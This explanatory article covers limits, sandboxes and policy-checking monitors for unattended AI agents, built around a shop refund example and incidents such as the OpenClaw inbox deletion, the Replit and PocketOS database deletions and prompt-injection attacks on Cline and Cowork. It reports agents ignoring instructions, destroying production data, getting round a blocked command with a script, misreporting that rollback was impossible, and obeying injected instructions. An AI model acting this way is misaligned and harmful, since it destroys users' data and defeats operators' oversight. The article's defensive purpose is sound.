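# Enforced limits or human supervision for AI agents that run unattended

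## What it means to run an agent unattended

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. The tools are functions that other software provides, such as reading a file, searching a database or sending a payment. A chatbot answers and waits for the next question, whereas an agent keeps going until it judges the task complete. This can take hours, often with nobody watching. The security firm Snyk, quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), described engineers whose automated loops fix tests and propose code changes while the engineers are away from their desks. Other agents maintain servers or pay out refunds on a schedule.

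Whoever starts an unattended agent (the operator) has to decide beforehand what controls apply between the model choosing an action and the agent carrying it out. Software can enforce limits, a person can approve or watch, or a second model can review each action.

### From proposal to effect

A language model on its own produces only text. An ordinary program, called the harness, runs the agent's loop and carries out its tool calls. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a Google system for checking agents' actions, describes this loop. The harness gives the model its current context, meaning the task and the history of earlier calls and their results. The model replies with the next tool call or ends the task. If the model makes a call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the history and repeats the process.

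A shop might run an agent that handles complaints every night. The agent reads a customer's message about a broken lamp, looks up the order, issues a refund and emails the customer. Each step is a tool call. For the refund, the model writes a request that names the tool and gives the order number, the amount ($64) and the card as arguments. This request is only text in the harness's memory, and no money moves until the harness passes it to the payment service.

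Checks belong in that gap. A component that checks every action against the rules before it takes effect is called a reference monitor. Tiffany and colleagues built one that forwards permitted calls, refuses all others, and returns each refusal to the model so that it can try something else. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, puts the check slightly further out, in a proxy between the agent and the server that hosts the tools. Both designs cover only the calls that pass through them. If the shop's agent could also run arbitrary commands on a machine that held the payment password, it might send money without ever calling the refund tool.

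The shop sets three limits at the checkpoint. No refund may exceed $100, money may go only to the card that paid for the order, and total refunds may not exceed $2,000 in one night. These are enforced limits because software outside the model applies them whatever the model decides. To do so, the harness needs the proposed amount, the order record and a running total that the model cannot alter. If the total is already $1,950 when the agent proposes a $64 refund for the lamp, the harness blocks it because the total would reach $2,014. The customer then has to wait, even though the complaint is genuine and the refund meets the other two limits.

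The nightly total is an execution bound, an enforced limit on what an agent can reach or how much it can do. Sandboxes are also execution bounds, since they limit which files and network addresses an agent can access. The other two limits are action rules, which allow or deny a tool call based on its type, its arguments or what happened before it. Developers write these rules in ordinary code or in a policy language, a formal language that a program can check.

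### Unattended is a matter of response time

An agent runs unattended when no one is available to respond in the time its next action takes. If the agent issues a refund at three in the morning, the refund goes through in about a second, but the shop's owner is asleep and can't respond until seven. She can read about the refund then and perhaps reverse it, but she did not supervise it. Much the same is true at noon if she is in a meeting and the agent acts every few seconds.

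She could have the harness send her an approval prompt, which is a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action, and hold the action until she answers. A four-hour delay does little harm to the customer with the broken lamp, but a server running out of disk space may not last that long. How long an action can wait therefore matters as much as where the person is.

Someone also has to decide what the harness does when it needs an answer and no one responds. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides for programmers, points out that scheduled jobs have no one to ask, so approval exists only where a developer has built it. The slides advise never treating an operator's unavailability as implied permission. A harness that follows this advice fails closed, meaning it stops the work when the control cannot run, while one that continues anyway fails open.

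OpenClaw is an open-source agent that spread quickly after its release in November 2025. By default, its harness denies a command that needs approval if no approval screen is reachable, according to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*. This protection applies only if the operator has asked for approvals. In the standard configuration for a single trusted operator, as OpenClaw documented it in May 2026, commands run on the host machine without an approval prompt.

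### An instruction to the model is not a limit

Many operators rely on a fourth device, telling the agent what not to do. A case from February 2026 shows how that can go wrong even for an expert. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had let OpenClaw sort a small test inbox for weeks before she pointed it at her real one. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to," an instruction she later posted and that appears in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

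The agent said it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue's screenshots, in The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*, show that she told it not to but it went ahead. It trashed or archived hundreds of messages. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Fortune). She ran to the computer and killed the agent's processes.

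Yue was awake, watching and objecting, but her objections reached the model only as more text, and nothing in the harness made a deletion depend on them. Killing the processes worked because it stopped the software that carried out the deletions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her afterwards that OpenClaw's code recognises a plain "stop" message. If they were right, the harness would have recognised that message itself, while her other orders could work only if the model followed them.

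She blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter summary. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she said the summary left out her instruction. No outside investigation has confirmed her explanation. When she confronted the agent, it replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. That reply is poor evidence against her explanation, since she had just repeated the rule in her question.

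An experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the explanation plausible. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in 2025, had tools to list, read and delete emails. Its instructions were to suggest deletions but not to act until it had permission. After about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the harness compacted the history into a summary. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary had lost the instruction to wait for permission in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions.

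Wang and colleagues also tried repeating the instruction immediately after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Forgetting cannot explain those failures, because the instruction was back in the agent's context.

Newer models do better than that while a rule remains visible. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven of them on requests that a stated rule prohibited, and none broke the rule while it was in the context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for one model to 59% for the worst two. One rule, which resembles the shop's, prohibited purchases above $100, and compaction raised violations of it by 43 percentage points. Chen deliberately used short summaries, and violations rose less when the summaries were longer. The effect disappeared in a smaller test that put the rule in the system message, the standing text that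 many harnesses keep intact during compaction.

A careful operator can therefore prevent most violations with written instructions. Without any rule, Chen's models took the prohibited action 47% of the time, so the instruction had a real effect, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. Chen's larger run with five of the models found no violations, but the 95% interval reached 1.4%, so the true rate could still be about one breach in every seventy tempting requests. The shop's harness compares the number in the amount field with 100 each time. That check can fail if the code is wrong or the call bypasses it, but the length of the night's history doesn't affect it.

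OpenClaw's *System prompt* makes the same distinction. It says that safety guardrails in the system prompt "guide model behavior but do not enforce policy", and it refers operators who want enforcement to tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and lists of permitted channels. After the inbox incident, Yue's agent saved her rule to its memory file as what it called a hard rule. The rule is still an instruction that the model could fail to follow, but it should survive compaction because the harness normally loads that file on every turn, unless the file grows so long that the harness truncates it.

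An earlier case had the same weakness. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit erased the production database of SaaStr, a software-business community, during a code freeze that the user had declared repeatedly. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. According to UT Austin's slides, the freeze existed only as instructions, while the agent's credentials gave it access to both the production and development databases. Credentials limited to the development database would have enforced the freeze. The agent also reported that rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

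### Three controls and two sources of trouble

Yan finds the same three designs in current products. In the first, users set reusable rules in advance and software applies them. In the second, a person decides on each action as it comes up. In the third, a second model, called a model reviewer, allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. Products often combine these designs. For example, a rule can tell the harness to ask someone, but the action then still needs a person's approval, which nobody is there to give in the middle of the night. The obvious measure of any of the three is its catch rate, the share of dangerous actions it stops, considered together with the number of legitimate actions it stops.

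Dangerous actions reach the checkpoint by two routes. One is prompt injection, in which someone tries to redirect the agent by hiding instructions in content it reads. Krebs on Security describes a case from January 2026 at Cline, a maker of coding assistants. Cline's automated workflow used an agent to sort incoming problem reports, and any user of the code-hosting site GitHub could trigger it by filing one. An attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. The attack also exploited other vulnerabilities, and it ended with OpenClaw installed on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

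The shop's agent is exposed in the same way because its job involves reading text from strangers. A complaint might contain an order to refund $900 to a different card. Two of the three limits would block that refund. None of the three would block an order to email one customer's address to another, because they all concern money. From its first night, the refund agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison, whom Krebs on Security also cites, warns about in any system.

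The other route is overreach, in which an agent does something the task didn't authorise. This can happen without an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues mention a web-browsing agent that met a "not found" message, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Yan separates overreach in action, such as phoning the airport when nobody requested a call, from overreach in data, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Both look helpful, so a person skimming a list of proposed actions could easily approve them.

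In the shop, the agent might overreach by being too generous. A customer complains about the lamp and mentions that an earlier parcel came late, and the agent refunds the earlier parcel too, sending $95 to the card on file. An injected instruction could produce the same call, and so could a customer who lied about the lamp. In each case, the harness checks the amount, the card and the night's total, finds nothing wrong and pays, because the call's arguments don't include the reason for the refund.

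## The case for limiting what an agent can reach and spend

The shop's nightly cap holds whether the agent is too generous, has misread a complaint or is following a stranger's orders. The cap can't distinguish a mistaken $95 refund from a correct one, but an execution bound requires no judgement about any single action, so a persuasive message can't raise it. It applies to the thousandth call just as it did to the first. The owner also knows before she goes to bed the most the refund tool could pay out by morning, even if every decision the agent makes is wrong.

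Brooker (2026) argues in *Agent Safety is a Box* that agents are useful because they find routes to a goal that nobody planned, and that it is hard to keep that freedom while guaranteeing what the model will think. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business AWS, would leave the model free and surround it with a strict layer of software that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. If that layer allows only one refund per order, and never more than the purchase price, the operator can calculate the largest possible payout without knowing about the latest prompt injection. AWS sells a layer of this kind, so Brooker has an interest in the conclusion, but the calculation is sound for any product that enforces both rules.

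Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Its *How we contain Claude across products* reports that training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as agents gain capabilities and access. An attacker can make many attempts to manipulate an agent that reads strangers' messages all night. On one prompt-injection benchmark, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the success rate rose to 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

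Limits on what an agent can reach can stop an attack that the model has no reason to suspect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to read the file that held the user's AWS credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences rely on the user's wishes, and this instruction came from the user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed it too. The company concluded that only limits on the environment could have stopped the theft, either by keeping the file out of reach or by blocking the upload. An agent can't send the contents of a file it can't open, though the exercise didn't test either limit.

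### Walls around files and processes

A program has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, and the kernel can refuse. Two kernel features, Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux, restrict what a process can request. Chromium, the open-source browser project, describes a Seatbelt policy as a list of the resources that a process and any programs it starts may use. Nono, an open-source tool for confining agents, uses both features. The restrictions last for the life of the process, as Help Net Security's *Nono* explains, so nothing the agent reads later can lift them.

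Limits must cover the child processes an agent starts, because coding agents write programs and then run them. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, gives this as the reason for enforcing limits in the operating system. A harness can inspect a command that starts a test script, but it can't see what the script does once it runs. Attackers exploit this gap by using a permitted tool to reach a restricted one.

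Agents can find the same gap without an attacker. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, describes a post he had seen about a user who blocked the standard command for deleting files. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then wrote a Python script that deleted them anyway. The story is second-hand, but it shows how the two kinds of check differ. The designer of a command filter has to anticipate the Python script, whereas the kernel receives a request to delete a file in either case.

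Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* describes a typical configuration, in which the sandbox denies all writes except in directories that the operator lists. A denied path stays denied even if it lies inside a permitted directory. Some files remain off limits whatever the operator's settings, including the shell's startup files, which run whenever the user opens a terminal. Without this protection, a confined agent could add a command to them at night that would run with the user's full rights the next morning.

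Claude Code's sandbox allows reading, restricts writing to the project folder and denies network access by default. Anthropic found that it cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure prevented harm, but fewer prompts matter for unattended work because the agent may have to wait for someone at each one.

Seatbelt and Landlock leave the agent on the same kernel as the rest of the machine, so the agent could escape through a flaw in that kernel. A micro virtual machine, or microVM, is a lightweight simulated computer with its own kernel. Docker's *Sandboxes* runs coding agents in microVMs on a laptop or in the cloud. The software consultancy INNOQ (2026) judged that Docker's combination of a microVM, restricted files, network rules and hidden credentials makes it largely safe to turn off approval prompts, but warned that the product is still young.

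Stronger isolation can make supervision harder. Anthropic ran the first version of Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a full virtual machine with access to little of the user's computer beyond a chosen folder. The isolation also prevented corporate security software on the host from inspecting activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators could retrieve event logs afterwards but couldn't monitor the agent live.

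### What NVIDIA makes mandatory

NVIDIA's Red Team lists three controls as mandatory, based on its experience of the most serious attacks through prompt injection:

- Block network connections except to known-good destinations. An attacker could otherwise take data out or open a remote connection into the machine.
- Block writes outside the active workspace. This protects startup files and stops an agent from replacing a common program with a doctored copy.
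- Block writes to configuration files everywhere, including inside the workspace. These files can define commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox.

The third control applies even when the user approves the change. NVIDIA wants users to edit those files by hand, so that no prompt can lead them to let the agent do it. The danger has come up in practice, as Anthropic received a report that Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings at startup and could run a command from them before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

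For most other actions, NVIDIA proposes to deny by default and let a person approve exceptions case by case. If nobody is available, each request for an exception is either refused or left waiting for a long time. An operator who wants the work finished by morning therefore has to list in advance every file and address the job needs. NVIDIA recommends but does not require blocking reads outside the workspace, using a separate kernel and hiding credentials, although the database deletion described below shows how much harm an agent can do with a credential it happens to read.

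### Connections and keys

A network allowlist usually works through a proxy, a program that relays the agent's traffic. The sandbox blocks all other routes out, and the proxy compares each destination with a list of permitted domains. NVIDIA also recommends restricting the lookups that turn domain names into network addresses, because an agent can smuggle data out in the names it looks up.

An attacker can still exploit a permitted destination. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher's report showed how a malicious file in the user's folder could supply hidden instructions and the attacker's own Anthropic key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as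 permission for everything the domain can do, and its proxy rejects any request that doesn't carry the session's own token.

Credentials need separate protection because an agent that holds a real one can leak or misuse it. Newer sandboxes give the agent a worthless placeholder instead. When the agent sends a request containing the placeholder, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real credential from secure storage before forwarding the request to an approved service. Nono does this and also limits each tool call to the files and addresses it needs, with permissions that expire when the call ends. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes the same approach for agents in its cloud.

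If an injected instruction makes the agent print all its passwords, the attacker gets only placeholders. But the agent can still use the real key through the proxy for anything the key and the proxy's rules permit. The shop's agent could refund every order in the database without ever learning the payment password, unless another limit stops it.

### Time, calls and money

Limits on quantity are the simplest bounds to write. The example code in Cloudflare's *Sandbox* stops a command and everything it started after 60 seconds, and shuts the sandbox down after the agent has been inactive for 10 minutes. Limits on calls contain repeated actions. If the shop's email service returned an error after each successful send, the agent might retry all night and send a customer the same apology hundreds of times. A limit of three messages per customer would stop this after the third, without anyone having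 to work out why the agent kept trying.

Numerical limits are harder to choose than to enforce. A 60-second limit on each command, for example, would kill a test suite that takes two minutes.

### Actions that someone can undo

An owner who wakes to a problem can do much more about it if the agent's actions are still reversible. A staged write holds proposed changes until someone releases the batch. A snapshot saves the state of a system so that someone can restore it. A delayed deletion hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Staging suits work that can wait until morning, while snapshots and delayed deletion let the agent keep working. Cowork instead lets users share a folder in a mode that allows the agent to read and write files but not delete them.

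A snapshot helps only if the agent can't destroy it along with the original. In early 2026 Grigorev approved a command from Claude Code that he thought would remove duplicate infrastructure. The agent had loaded the configuration of his live website, so the command destroyed his production database, and AWS deleted the nightly snapshots with it. AWS had kept a hidden copy, which took 24 hours to restore. Grigorev now exports a backup every night to storage unconnected to the database.

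Restoring a snapshot cannot unsend an email, and a refund may be hard to recover once the customer has spent it. For such actions, the operator has to rely on limits that apply before the agent acts.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The most instructive case has first-hand accounts from both companies involved. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

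The agent needed an access token, and it searched until it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and he says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he didn't know it could also be used to delete volumes. The project had written rules against destructive actions, but the agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

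When Crane wrote, the data still seemed lost, and he had fallen back on a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered everything, according to the provider's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane says every Railway token has full power, but Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment and didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that this token had far more access than its purpose required and that Railway carried out the deletion immediately.

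Several of the limits described above might not have prevented the deletion. A ban on writing outside the workspace covers local files, but this deletion happened on Railway's servers. A network allowlist would probably have included Railway if the staging work needed it. Blocking reads outside the workspace would have hidden the token only if its file was stored outside the workspace, and Crane doesn't say whether it was.

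If the only Railway token on the machine had been limited to staging, Railway would have refused the agent's deletion request. Delayed deletion would have limited the damage even with the powerful token. Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the interface that the agent called did not. Railway has since added the delay there. With it, Crane could have restored the database that afternoon.

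### Strands Box

AWS combined most of these mechanisms in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for recent Macs that it released as a preview in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, Seatbelt confines the agent, and the agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic must each pass through one of four checkpoints. Each checkpoint submits the action to a rule engine, which denies anything that no rule permits. A network gateway replaces placeholder keys with real ones.

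Operators write the rules in Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released in August 2026. AWS's earlier language, Cedar, evaluates one request at a time, while Dogwood rules can also depend on what the agent has already done (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). The rules work across tools because all four checkpoints write to one shared event history. For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script.

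The same history supports limits on quantity. One of Brooker's examples caps payments at $100 a day. In another AWS example, an agent that handles technical incidents can post to the messaging service Slack at most three times in 10 minutes. The gateway rejects a fourth post with an error that identifies the rule, so the agent can wait instead of trying to post another way.

A sample rule from Strands, the AWS toolkit that includes Box, forbids the agent to publish code unless the tests have passed within the last hour. When the agent tries to publish, the engine searches the history for a test command that finished without an error. The rule doesn't require the code to have stayed the same since then, so an agent could pass the tests, change a file and publish the untested version half an hour later.

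Operators can also weaken the design by accident. If they grant the agent direct access to a folder, the operating system enforces that grant and the rule engine receives no record of what the agent reads there. A rule about customer data would then never take effect for that folder. For the rule to work, the operator has to make the agent reach those files through the checkpoints.

Brooker acknowledges a larger drawback, which is that Strands Box has a bigger trusted computing base (all the code that must work correctly for the limits to hold) because it includes complex components such as its own command interpreters. AWS wrote them in Rust, a language that prevents some common memory errors, and tested them heavily, but he accepts that "more code means more opportunity for bugs" and that a bug could let an action bypass the rules. Anthropic's experience supports his caution, since its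 established isolation software proved dependable while the proxy it had built itself let the Cowork files out. Box's finer control also relies on new code of this kind, so an operator who only needs to restrict access to some files takes on less risk by using the operating system's own features.

### Permitted tools, wrong uses

Isolation determines which tools and data an agent can reach, but not whether it uses them correctly. NVIDIA says its guidance doesn't address inaccurate or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. Such errors can also be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned document leads an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

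The shop could run its refund agent in a sandbox that reaches only the order database, the payment service and the mail server. The agent would hold no real passwords and stay under the nightly cap. If a complaint led the agent to email one customer's address to another, the message would still go out, because the mail server would be on the allowlist and the proxy would supply the password. A Dogwood rule could block all email after the agent has read a customer's record, but the agent has to read that record to answer the complaint, so the rule would also block legitimate replies.

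## The case for rules that check every action

The shop could make that email harder to send with a narrower action rule. The harness would check the order number in each lookup and allow the call only if the order belongs to the customer whose complaint the agent is handling. The agent could still read the record it needs to answer the complaint, but it couldn't fetch another customer's address. A sandbox couldn't enforce this rule, because every lookup goes to the same permitted database.

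Rules that check every action let an operator give an agent a powerful tool and still control each use of it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) points out that an email may be safe when its text draws only on a public document and unsafe when it draws on an untrusted document and a sensitive file. An operator who can only switch email on or off must either risk a leak or stop the agent from doing its job. A rule that checks each email can allow the safe ones and block the rest.

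### What a reference monitor needs

James Anderson set out the idea of the reference monitor in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a paper from a Chinese security company, lists the three classic requirements as complete mediation, tamper resistance and verifiability.

Complete mediation means every action goes through the monitor, so the shop's agent can't avoid a check by running its own commands to pay a refund. Tamper resistance means the agent can't change the monitor, its rules or the records it consults, such as the night's running total. Verifiability means people can confirm that the monitor works correctly, which is easier when the trusted computing base is small.

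This list doesn't include the agent's intentions. Palumbo and colleagues treat the model as a black box that may attempt anything, so they don't have to work out why it proposed a particular email.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program and stop it. Such a monitor sees only the history so far and the next proposed action. It can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. Rules of this form are safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. For example, a monitor can enforce "No refund exceeds $100" by checking each proposed amount and blocking a call for $101 before it runs.

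A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that every complaint eventually receives a reply. At any point in the night, an unanswered complaint might still get a reply, so the monitor never has a reason to stop the agent. Stopping it would only ensure that the reply never comes. Adding a deadline doesn't help much. If the rule requires a reply by seven o'clock, the monitor can detect at seven that the agent has broken it, but halting the agent can't prevent the deadline from passing without a reply.

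Tiffany and colleagues accept this limit for Sapien, their system at Google. If an injected instruction makes the agent abandon its task, the agent makes no forbidden call and Sapien does nothing. In the shop, rules can prevent bad refunds, but the owner needs another way to find out that the agent stopped work at midnight.

Schneider also showed that some policies can't be judged from a single run. Whether an email reveals a secret depends on whether the agent would have written it differently if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that took place. So the monitor has to enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on outside email once the agent has read the secret. This is safe but blocks some emails that would have revealed nothing.

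Monitors that can alter actions can enforce more rules than monitors that can only stop the program. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied them in the 2000s under the name edit automata. An edit automaton can let an action through, stop the program, hold an action back or insert one of its own. Suppose the shop requires every refund to have a matching entry in its accounts. A monitor that can only stop the agent has trouble enforcing this rule, because there is always a moment when the refund has gone out and the entry hasn't yet been made. An edit automaton can hold the refund until the agent proposes the entry and then release both, or it can write the entry itself.

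Editing can even enforce some liveness properties, if the monitor has an acceptable action to insert. The shop's monitor could send a standard acknowledgement to every customer the agent has ignored, though it couldn't write a useful answer to the complaint. Holding actions back also has a practical limit, because an agent that needs a refund's confirmation number for its next step can't continue while the monitor is holding the refund.

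### Rules about a single call

Policy languages differ mainly in how much of the past a rule can take into account. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, built one of the simplest. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must hold) and an enforcement action. The shop's rule about cards could look like this, where the exclamation mark means "not":

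```
rule @refund_card
trigger Refund
check
    !is_original_card
enforce
    stop
end
```

A rule applies only when all its conditions are true, so the $100 ceiling needs its own rule. A developer also has to define `is_original_card` for the shop's systems. Most of the checking happens in that code, which has to find the order and compare the two cards.

Besides stopping an action, AgentSpec can run a predefined action, ask the user or make the model reconsider. An operator who wants an enforced limit should avoid the last option because it leaves the decision with a model. In the paper's example, AgentSpec asks the user to confirm a money transfer that isn't going to a family member, which works better when the user is present than for a job that runs at night.

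Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. Their rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, on prompts covering 25 types of vulnerability. The rules also prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of robot tasks and kept self-driving systems within the law in all the scenarios tested. The checks took milliseconds. These results show that the mechanism works once someone has written suitable rules for the hazards.

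The paper also reports results for rules written by OpenAI's o1 model. For the robots, the rules had a precision of 95.56%, so nearly everything they flagged was dangerous, but a recall of 70.96%, so they missed about three dangers in ten. o1's rules also caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented law-breaking in five of eight driving scenarios. When an agent runs unattended, missing a danger is a more serious error than blocking a safe action, because the dangerous action goes ahead, whereas a wrongful block leaves a complaint unanswered until morning.

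Progent, a 2025 system by Shi, He and colleagues, also applies its rules to individual calls. Tiffany and colleagues describe a rule as allowing or denying a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, with a fallback for blocked calls. The shop's rule would allow refund calls of up to $100, and otherwise deny the call and return an error to the agent.

The ceiling is easy to write because it is the same for every refund. The correct card differs for each order, and the agent learns it only by looking up the order. Progent can handle this by giving tool results to a model that updates the rules as the work proceeds, but that model may then be reading text from the same strangers as the agent.

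### Rules about the order of calls

A rule that can refer to earlier calls doesn't need a model to update it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case similar to the shop's. A simulated customer returns an order paid for by credit card and insists on a refund to a PayPal account. The store's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions and still tried to send the money to PayPal.

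Their system, Agent-C, lets developers state what must have happened before a given call. Adapted to the shop, its notation would give something like this:

```
before(
    refund(order_id=o, card=c), True,
    f:get_order(order_id=o),
    state(same_card(o, c)) == true
)
```

The agent may refund order *o* to card *c* only if it has already looked up order *o* and the shop's records show that card *c* paid for it. The last line is a state check, which queries the shop's systems directly, so the rule doesn't depend on the agent having copied the card number correctly or on the card appearing in the history.

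Agent-C records every call, result and relevant piece of tool state in a trace. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the rules into a logical formula. It then gives the formula to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, it can do this while the model is still writing the call, replacing only the argument that breaks the rule. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to request a whole new call from their models.

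Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. Conformance, which measures how well agents followed the tool-use policy, rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Open-weight models averaged 37.79% without controls, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. DynaGuard, a model that reviews the agent's output against a written policy, raised their average to 73.8%.

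A correctly built monitor should score 100% on the rules it enforces, so it matters more whether the agents could still do their jobs. They did slightly better, with utility rising from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues count a task towards utility only if the agent completes it within the policy, so some of the gain may come from agents that used to break a rule to finish a task and now finish it without breaking one. The figures therefore don't show that more customers got what they asked for.

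Another of the paper's rules requires an agent to identify the customer by email before it opens an order, and the order must belong to that customer. The shop needs nearly the same rule to protect addresses. Each τ-bench conversation has one customer, but the shop's agent works through many complaints in one night. Once it has identified the lamp customer, the rule would still be satisfied when the next person asks about the lamp customer's order. The shop could avoid this by starting a fresh session for each complaint.

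### Rules written for one task

The rules so far apply to every job the agent does. This suits the shop, whose agent does one kind of work, but a general assistant might have to send money for one task and only summarise an inbox for the next. A fixed rule would either allow payments during the summary or block payments the user wants. Sapien therefore has a model write a new policy for each task. That model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker's text can't reach it at this stage.

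A Sapien policy is a regular expression, a pattern normally used to match sequences of characters, applied here to sequences of tool calls. If the owner asks the agent to refund the lamp on order 4417, the policy could be:

```
get_order(order_id="4417")@order .
    refund(order_id="4417",
           amount=PREDICATE(within_price),
           card=PREDICATE(same_card))
```

The dot means "then", so the agent must look up the order before it refunds it. `@order` stores the lookup result under a name. The two predicates, which are short Python functions, compare the proposed amount and card with that result. The pattern contains one refund and no repetition sign, so a second refund doesn't match. An agent that also tried to refund the customer's late parcel would get an error showing which step the policy allows.

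Two further features handle tasks that a pattern can't fully describe in advance. If the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list on a web page, the policy contains a gap that a model fills in after the agent has fetched the page. If a condition concerns meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, a predicate can use a model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question. An attacker might manipulate the answer, but it can only narrow what the rest of the policy permits, so the attacker still couldn't change the email's recipient, for example.

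#### The worst-case test

Most security tests measure how often an agent falls for a planted injection, so their results depend on both the strength of the rules and the model's resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes-or-no check by a model gave the answer the attacker wanted, and that any gap filled from text the attacker could influence permitted everything.

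They did this with four recent models on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking, which they paired with attacker goals to make 949 attacks. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of these attacks, depending on which model wrote the policies. A plain list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 83–87%. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks with over 600 tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote policies for all 108 tasks, which ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for the tool lists. On a sample of 20 tasks with 40 attacks, Sapien's figure ranged from 62.5% to 85.0% across the four models. Each attack in this sample counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little.

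The longer tasks also involve different attacks. AgentDojo includes attacker goals, and many of them need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Toolathlon, which has the longer tasks, includes none, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote goals that use the task's own tools and data. In one example, the agent has to compile interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent has to write to that file either way, so no rule about tools, order or file names can distinguish the honest summary from the false one.

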